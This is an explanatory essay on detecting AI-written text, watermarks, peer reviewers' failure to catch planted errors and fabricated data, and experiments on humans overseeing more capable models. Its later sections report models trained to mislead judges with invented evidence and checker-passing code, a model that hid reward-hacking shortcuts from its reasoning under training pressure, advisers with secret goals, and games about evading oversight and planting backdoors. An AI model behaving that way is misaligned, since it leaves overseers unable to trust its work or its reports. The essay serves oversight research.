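| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The newest models' writing was harder to detect for every generation of detectors except the oldest, which missed most AI text regardless of which model wrote it. But improvements in the detectors had a much larger effect. The 2026 detectors missed far less of the newest models' writing than the 2024–25 detectors missed of the oldest models' writing.

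The averages also combine 2026 detectors that performed very differently. Better writing lowered accuracy mainly for the weaker ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 93% when the AI texts came from GPT-3.5 to 74% when they came from Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model. GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed between 98% and 99% whichever model wrote the texts.

Some of that trouble may come from the detector's unfamiliarity with newer models rather than from their skill. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the exact model behind a text, it was right for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its training data presumably included much less of the newer models' writing. By contrast, *LLMTrace* (2025) found that newer models were, if anything, easier to detect. But its detectors had trained on more text from models like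 the newer ones, and the paper warns against concluding that newer models are inherently easier to detect.

The detectors that kept up with stronger writers were among the most capable models available, and older detectors did badly, so these results don't show that a weak checker can keep up with a strong writer. A person checking text without such a tool doesn't automatically improve when a new model comes out.

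### Why adaptation matters more than skill

A detector relies on some difference between two kinds of text, and a writer can improve greatly without removing it. Madison could have become a better essayist and still hardly ever written "upon". But someone trying to avoid detection can look for the differences the detector relies on and change those. If they can see its scores, they don't need to understand why a change works. In a 2026 test by Karr and colleagues, two commercial detectors flagged less than 4% of AI-written text that had been reworked to avoid detection.

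Training can have a similar effect. Suppose raters dislike phrases that sound like AI. A model trained on their ratings will use those phrases less, so a detector that relies on them will miss more of the model's text, even though nobody was trying to fool it. Training on human approval can also make human judges less accurate by removing the signs they rely on.

Skill still helps a writer adapt, because a better writer can change more of a text without spoiling it. But a very capable model that has not been pushed to avoid a detector may be easier to catch than a weaker model that has.

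Detectors also adapt, by training on newer text, so it matters which side adapts last. A student can test an essay on today's detectors before submitting it, but can't revise it afterwards to fool later ones. Guttenberg likewise couldn't revise his thesis once it was printed.

### Watermarks

The owner of a model can make its text easier to detect by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern. In one widely studied method, a secret procedure uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model chooses the next word. The model then favours green words. A reader sees ordinary text, but the owner can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. If a text has T words, G of them green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, the test score is

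z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The score is how many standard deviations the number of green words is above what chance would produce. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A person would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. If the text has 140, the score is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this method caught 99.8% of watermarked text in one test, with a false positive rate of 1%.

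A watermark can bring the total variation distance (TV) between the model's text and human text close to 1 however human the writing sounds, so the model can become a better writer without becoming harder to detect. The checker doesn't need to be a good reader either. But this works only if the model's owner wants the text to be recognisable, and a company that sells essays to students wants the opposite.

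Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. In a 20-word text with the same proportion of green words, 14 out of 20, a person would reach that count by chance about 6% of the time. Rewording can weaken the pattern, and someone who learns it can imitate it so that a human text appears to come from the model. Sadasivan and colleagues add that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major models carry them, since people could otherwise switch to one that doesn't.

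That condition doesn't seem to hold yet. Bevendorff and colleagues write that many AI companies now embed watermarks, but Yuan and colleagues found that most of the 15 models they tested had none enabled. Even when a company had announced a watermark, Yuan's team couldn't always confirm that it applied to the version they used. In 2026 the PAN workshop added a contest to measure how well watermarks survive changes to the text. Contestants' programs insert a watermark into an existing text, the organisers alter the text in ways they don't disclose, and the programs then try to detect the watermark.

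A developer can also attach a signed record of how a text was produced. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove the record is true or complete. Like an edit log, the record may not show that a student was retyping someone else's text.

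## Is it harder to find errors than to find out who wrote something?

Mosteller and Wallace could identify Madison's essays by counting small words, without judging his arguments, and experts could recognise AI-written articles without knowing the subject. But a reader usually has to understand the subject to judge whether an article is right, because a false statement can have the same style as a true one.

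Errors are not always harder to find. It took specialists to notice that AI-written research proposals contained borrowed ideas, and someone who knows little about a field can sometimes find errors or invented data with simple arithmetic. But experiments suggest that even expert reviewers miss most errors in a paper, and the simple checks mainly catch careless people.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

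Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted but not yet published, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the added weaknesses. According to the summary in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), nobody found more than five.

The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. One group didn't know it was in a study and did no better than the others, so the low numbers probably aren't due to reviewers making less effort in an artificial test.

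In *Peer review*, Martyn (2011) later discussed the results in an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor explains that a reviewer has to know about study design, data analysis and sources of bias as well as the subject of the paper, and needs at least a couple of hours. He then admits that hardly anyone is trained to review papers.

A larger trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers were asked to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The papers described randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, which doctors in any specialty should be able to follow. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

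The error the reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to groups. Even so, fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

These counts may understate what reviewers can do. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who reviewed the paper with eight errors, wrote to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked for one. A reviewer who has already found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. But this can't explain why reviewers who were willing to see a paper published found even fewer errors than those who rejected it.

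### Does training help?

The BMJ trial also tested training. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others received a package to study at home, and a control group had no training. The second paper went out two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the results for both.

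| Training | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. The improvement was smaller for the third paper, and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' earlier performance and the number of comparisons. Even the best group missed almost two thirds of the major errors. More than 80% of the people who gave an opinion after the workshop had expected their reviews to improve.

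Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed the evidence up to April 2022 and found ten trials of training, only one of which measured its effect on finding errors. The review reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, figures that appear to come from the third paper in the BMJ trial. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty.

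The workshop on bought essays seemed to help more, with markers' sensitivity rising from 58% to 82%. That experiment had no control group, but part of the difference may be real, because the markers practised on essays much like the ones they then judged. An error in a paper can be a wrong formula, a missing control group or a conclusion that the data don't support, so practice on one kind of error may not help much with another.

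### Comparing errors with authorship

In a study of seven medical journals, three of which routinely hid authors' names from reviewers, researchers asked reviewers of anonymized papers whether they could tell who had written them. About four in ten could, according to the results the Peer Review Congress published. Those who couldn't had generally published less and had less reviewing experience. Martyn points out that authors often cite their own earlier work, which reveals who they are without any analysis of style.

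Four in ten is higher than the quarter to a third of planted errors that reviewers found, and readers have done better in other studies of whether they can tell who wrote a text. Untrained markers caught 58% of bought assignments, and the majority vote of five experienced readers was right about 299 of 300 human and AI articles. But this comparison is very rough. Someone judging whether an essay was bought answers one yes-or-no question and will sometimes be right by guessing. A reviewer has to search a whole paper without knowing how many errors it contains or what they look like. Researchers could also raise or lower the detection rate by planting more or less obvious errors.

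It may be fairer to compare the markers' decisions with the reviewers' verdict on the whole paper. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers bad enough that reviewers should have rejected them, and 76% of the reviewers who received no training recommended rejecting the second one. By that measure, reviewers detected bad papers more often than markers detected bought essays. However, the trial included no sound papers, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and nobody knows how often the same reviewers would have rejected good work.

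The reviewers' 30% is the relevant figure for a checker who wants to repair a piece of work and then rely on it, because that requires finding every serious error. A checker who only has to accept or reject the work can stop at the first fatal flaw.

More reviewers would find more errors. If each one had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, two would find 51% of the errors and five would find 83%. Adding real reviewers would help less than this, because they tend to notice the same errors, such as the biased assignment of patients, and miss the same ones.

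### Impossible averages

A few errors show up in the numbers alone. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check whether a reported average is possible. It applies to data that consist of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers must add up to a whole number, so if N people answered and a paper gives the mean M to two decimal places, there must be a whole-number total that satisfies

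(M − 0.005) × N ≤ total < (M + 0.005) × N

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.47 from 20 people who each gave a whole-number answer. That mean is impossible, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. A reader can work this out without knowing what the question was.

With 20 people, a mean can end in only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a made-up mean with random decimals has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that five such means all pass is about 1 in 3,000. With 50 people, half of made-up means would pass, and with 100 or more, all of them would, so the test is useful only for small samples.

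A result can also fail the test because the checker made a mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several means that seemed impossible if each participant had given one rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. In the example above, if each of the 20 people had given three ratings, there would be 60 numbers, and a total of 208 would give a mean of 3.47. The checker has to know how the researchers calculated the score, but doesn't have to be an expert on smell.

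The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and a score made up of eight yes-or-no items. The trial reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give means of 5.675 and 5.775, which round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Both means therefore fail the check, but an honest researcher who cut off the third decimal instead of rounding would have reported 5.67 and 5.77. The journal later retracted the article after other concerns about its data and p-values.

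GRIM catches people who invent averages or miscopy them, but it never catches someone who invents 20 individual answers and calculates the mean in a spreadsheet.

### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, looked for fabrication in clinical trials by checking the table, included in most trial reports, that compares the groups' age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. Readers often skip this table. If the researchers really assigned patients at random, any differences between the groups are due to chance, and Carlisle could calculate how large they should be.

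For each characteristic, the method calculates a p-value, the probability that random assignment would produce a difference at least as large as the reported one. Over many honest trials, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who makes up a table may make the groups' averages nearly identical, which produces too many p-values close to 1, or implausibly far apart. The method then combines a trial's p-values into one. For example, the probability that ten characteristics would all have p-values above 0.8 by chance is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. This assumes that the characteristics are independent, but some, such as height and weight, are not.

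According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Carlisle reported in 2012 that one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have been properly randomised, and an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers. He later checked 5,087 published trials, mostly in anaesthesia, and found more non-random results than chance would explain. In 2016 the journal *Anaesthesia* decided to screen every randomised trial it received.

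An unusual table can have causes other than fraud. *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy*, a study of anaesthesia and pain trials, examined 11,516 tests of differences between groups at the start of a trial. About 576 should have been statistically significant by chance, but only 424 were. Some trial authors may have invented groups that were too similar. Others may have used methods that deliberately balance the groups, or left embarrassing differences out of the table.

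A normal table isn't proof of honesty either. Levayer and colleagues applied a similar check to trials of spinal treatments in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, found no sign of widespread non-random assignment, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objects that such a check can find errors and improbable data, but only an investigation can establish their cause. This seems right, and it also applies to a clean result, because a fabricator who generates imaginary patients with a computer and assigns them to groups at random will produce a normal table.

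Carlisle found false data much more often when he could see the data behind the tables. Among 526 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020, he judged that 44% of those with data on individual patients contained false data, compared with 2% of those without. The journal didn't request these data at random, so the trials it chose may have been worse to begin with. But a spreadsheet can show problems that aren't visible in averages, such as blocks of patients copied from one part of the file to another.

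### Phrases that gave paper mills away

Paper mills sell fabricated papers, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. In 2021 the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to "tortured phrases", their name for strange substitutes for technical terms in published papers. Examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "colossal information" for "big data".

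The phrases probably came from software that replaces words with synonyms so that text matching won't find the original. Some of the bought essays that Lines examined also contained odd synonyms, apparently for the same reason. But these substitutions make the text detectable in another way. A program can search millions of papers for a list of such phrases, and a reader only has to know the usual term to see that something is wrong.

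Reviewers and editors had supposedly read these papers before publication. They have also let through worse papers. *The Peer Review Process* recounts how students wrote a program, SCIgen, that generates nonsense papers, some of which passed peer review. It is hard to believe anyone read those carefully, so they are better evidence of neglect than of what a competent reviewer would miss.

A tortured phrase is mainly evidence of where a text came from. It suggests that somebody ran the text through a program, which an honest author with poor English might also do, but it doesn't show that the results are false. Tortured phrases are also easy to avoid now. A paper mill that uses a language model will leave fewer of them, because the model can reword a copied paragraph and keep "artificial intelligence" as it is.

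### AI tools that look for errors

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort needed to write a plausible paper used to give peer review some help. AI has greatly reduced that effort without making it correspondingly easier to check whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Ma considers automated checking too weak to close the gap, citing tests in which models missed most of the significant errors in scientific papers.

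One such test, SPOT (Son and colleagues, 2025), used 83 papers with 91 known errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Its precision was 6%, so a person using it would have had to check about 16 reported errors to find a known one. Some of the other 15 may also have been real errors, because the test counted only those already on its list.

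Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had people examine the reported mistakes instead. They built a checker using GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers, looking for objective mistakes such as incorrect formulas or calculations. Experts confirmed 263 of 316 reported mistakes, a precision of 83%. This is far higher than 6%, but many of the mistakes were minor, and objective mistakes are the easiest kind to confirm once somebody has pointed them out. Precision also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Both studies used 2025 models, and current ones are much stronger, so Ma's view of automated checking may already be too pessimistic.

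AI can also make the simple arithmetic checks easier to apply. The program Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper, but it can only read results in one strict format. In a student thesis, Pleunes used a language model to extract the results first, with 97% to 99% accuracy, and wrote a similar program for GRIM. Those figures measure how accurately the numbers were extracted, not how accurately mistakes were found. Once the numbers are extracted correctly, the programs need only ordinary arithmetic to check them.

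Ma would rather have authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would record these links once, so each reader wouldn't have to work them out from the prose. A reviewer could then check one link at a time, which would replace part of an open-ended check with smaller, bounded ones. A blueprint wouldn't help much against invented data, because a made-up measurement can support a claim as well as a real one.

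### What knowing the author tells an evaluator

In Godlee and colleagues' experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers who knew the authors' names were more likely to recommend rejection. Hiding the names roughly halved the odds of that recommendation, although the uncertainty was large (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.3 to 1.0). Both groups noticed about the same number of errors, so if the effect is real, knowing the names changed reviewers' recommendations without helping them find more errors.

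Martyn mentions a well-known study in which Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published psychology papers by researchers at prestigious departments and resubmitted them to the same journals under different names and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for supposedly serious flaws in the methods. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions, so a lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine. Many people took the result as evidence of prejudice against unknown authors. Under either explanation, the reviewers' judgment of whether the work was sound doesn't look very reliable.

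A smaller example comes from the BMJ trial, where some reviewers searched for the test papers and found that they came from articles already in print. Schroter and colleagues report that this led some of them to assume the papers were good, while others realised that someone had deliberately spoiled the papers and looked harder for errors.

Knowing who wrote something still helps a reviewer decide where to look. A reader who knows that a drug company paid for a review article has a reason to check which harms it leaves out. When one of a researcher's trials turns out to be invented, it makes sense to examine the others. Ma suggests checking a paper written by a model for references that don't exist, code that doesn't match the described method, and results that the stated procedure didn't produce. A tired graduate student would make different mistakes, so a reviewer with only a few hours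 can plan them better by knowing who wrote the paper.

But the reviewer still has to check the work for errors, whoever wrote it. Many of the essays that researchers bought from ghostwriters earned passing grades, and an honest scientist can publish a wrong result. Mosteller and Wallace needed years of work to establish who wrote something. An overseer may already know for certain that a model wrote an analysis and still have no idea whether the analysis is correct.

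## How well do people judge work by models more capable than they are?

In experiments, people who judged a model's work without help accepted many wrong answers, and training the model to win approval made them accept even more. They made fewer mistakes, though still many, when a second model argued the other side or warned them. People hardly need to judge some mathematical work, because a program can check it.

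Some of this evidence is indirect. Some experiments made judging difficult by limiting the judges' time rather than by using a model more capable than the judges. Others used AI judges instead of people.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers better or only more convincing. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

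Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For the programs, the researchers watched people check code and found that these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem.

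Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students then judged the models' outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, first reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
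|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward on the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that judges caught fell from 59% to 35%. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

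The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions were no harder after training. The judges also put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong answers got through

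The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the judge wrote them after the training had finished. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the judges' own tests revealed errors only in the untrained model's program.

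The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with more complicated loops and fewer separate functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

On the reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case, the trained version defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the judge gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained version also defended the same answer throughout, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

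Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The imperfect rewards therefore seem to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. An earlier version had an AUROC of 0.99 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but the detector did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A detector that has passed a test on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

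### What short time limits and small models leave open

The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or a little under 4,000 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, but the judges had only three minutes, so they could compare the model's argument only with the parts of the passage they managed to find.

The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so people could do the task better than these models, and the judges mainly lacked time. The experiment is a good test of scalable oversight as Amodei and colleagues defined it, which is about how to use limited human attention. It is a weaker test of Bowman and colleagues' version, in which the model is better at the task than its overseers. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' skill or time, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if the judges had half an hour.

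Today, a developer training a model to program would probably run every available test, which would make the reward much harder to exploit. A larger model might also find it easier to learn the right answer than to learn what fools a judge, or it might be better at both. The percentages from 2024 therefore can't be applied to current models. But a larger model would face the same incentive wherever a wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one.

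### Training that acts on a model's written reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it for signs of cheating. This written reasoning is a form of process evidence, and training can make it unreliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Google used the run to study what happened to shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that works only on the expected tests.

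According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. But if the features of the solutions are a good indication of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the model mentioned shortcuts less often because of the training pressure on its reasoning.

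This was one small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product, so the percentages may not hold for full-scale training.

### How debate works

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge. The judge may be unable to find a flaw in a long argument, but the opposing model can win by pointing it out. The judge only has to decide whether that objection is right. The method relies on a lie being easier to refute than to defend.

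Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic aircraft. For each question, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge chose the statement that seemed correct and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
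2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each received one statement to defend.
3. Both wrote an argument of up to 100 words at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last.
4. They read each other's arguments and wrote two more rounds in the same way.
5. The judge read all three rounds and chose again.

The judges were members of the public without expertise in the topics. The researchers picked them so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. For comparison, other participants talked to a single expert model that defended one of the statements. It defended the false statement as often as the true one.

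### Results with human judges

The table shows the share of correct choices. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, and the two rows on voting come from a second analysis of the same judgments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single expert model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
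| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate but not after a conversation with a single expert, though that conversation did make them more confident. One would expect this from a persuasive adviser who is wrong half the time.

The judges were still fairly unreliable after reading the debates. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The debate clearly improved their answers, but it isn't clear that they ended up better than guessing, because people choosing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The group that read debates also had more room to improve, since it started ten points lower than the group that spoke to the single expert.

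Voting gave the best results. In a weighted vote, each judge's choice counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If two people choose the first statement with a confidence of 40 each and one chooses the second with a confidence of 90, the second wins by 90 to 80. This can work because confident judges were more often right. Judges who had read a debate on the question chose correctly 61% of the time. When their confidence was at least 85, as it was for 28% of their choices, they were correct 75% of the time.

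Some groups discussed a debate for up to ten minutes after reading it, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Why AI judges gained in one study and not in another

Replacing the people with weaker models gave mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant change). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon correct answers. Carro and colleagues also gave some models false beliefs before the debate, but in most of these tests debate didn't significantly raise accuracy. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly raise it either.

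*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results with a different kind of debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with having the first model argue for its solution without a critic.

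They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything can't do well. For a sample of correct verdicts, they also read the explanations to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking without a critic | Judge did its own checking in a debate |
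|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With only five pairs, these explanations are tentative.

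The improvement came largely from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is useful for training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

The difference between the two studies may be due to what the judge could check. When a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program on that input. But if one debater says an aircraft accident ended a commercial service and the other says the aircraft was only on a test flight, the judge can't tell from the transcript who is right, because both debaters can make up details. The people in Carro and colleagues' study had the same difficulty but still improved, perhaps because they knew so little at the start that even an argument they couldn't verify was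 informative.

### Larger gaps in capability

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment the judges were weaker than the debaters, but usually by one model size or version. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it, and they rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

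1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a one in 11 chance against an opponent rated 400 points higher. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers estimated the relationship between the two separately for overseers and opponents in each game.

They also allowed the overseer to work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the most capable model. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Five steps with a 90% chance each would succeed together only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

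- 51.7% in debate, where the overseer had to pick the correct side
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them
- 10.0% in a game of finding a backdoor in a program
- 9.4% in a role-playing game about an AI trying to escape from a company

The chances fell further when the model at the end of the chain was stronger. A judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time, so the 51.7% for debate may not mean the judge learned much, even though it looks much better than the other results.

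How fast each side improves matters more for the future than any one of these percentages. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, the attackers improved faster than the overseers because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid their backdoors better.

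All the players were models from 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and that acting out an escape in a game is very different from actually escaping. The results are a reason to measure how an oversight method performs at several capability gaps between the overseer and the model, but they don't predict how often human overseers would fail.

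### Is one good criticism enough?

The judge may not need a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the proposed solution and the critic's first statement, the successful pairs did just as well, and the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the two programming pairs where they tried it, having a second model independently argue for its own solution still worked less well than debate. The judge seems to have benefited from a specific objection rather than from reading more argument.

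Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), both cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and in code written by models. Leike had this kind of help in mind when he described a model pointing to a bug that a person can confirm. The models writing the critiques also invented problems, so people had to check the critiques too. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

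A critic can also be useful when it is weaker than the model it criticises. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions with help from an AI adviser. They chose whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In half of the conversations, the adviser had a secret goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. In half of the experimental conditions, a weaker model also read the conversation and could send the person private warnings.

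People chose the option the adviser was secretly promoting 65.4% of the time without these warnings and 30.4% of the time with them. Some would have chosen it without any persuasion, so 65.4% overstates the adviser's influence, but the difference between the two groups is large. The difference was smallest for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

The warnings also made people distrust honest advisers. The share who made the right choice with an honest adviser fell by 8.6 points. Half of the advisers in the experiment were dishonest. If only one in 20 were, the warnings would prevent about 18 bad choices in 1,000 decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. They would prevent more than they spoiled only if at least a fifth of advisers were dishonest. Some of the spoiled choices were minor mistakes, such as sharing a single file instead of a whole folder. The dishonest adviser was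 not trained to get past the warnings, so a model that had adapted to them might do better.

A second model can help find wrong answers without writing a criticism. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model's answer was according to another, using the same perplexity formula as some detectors of AI text. On a set of multiple-choice questions, this predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the second model's lead in capability made no clear difference on those questions, though a stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia. The models were all small, and an AUROC of 0.73 is high enough for deciding which answers to check first but too low for deciding which to accept.

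### When the answer key is wrong

All of these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answer, and the answer key can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another set of programming problems, the transcripts showed that some tests didn't match the instructions, so a program could follow the instructions and still fail. The researchers made a revised version of the set.

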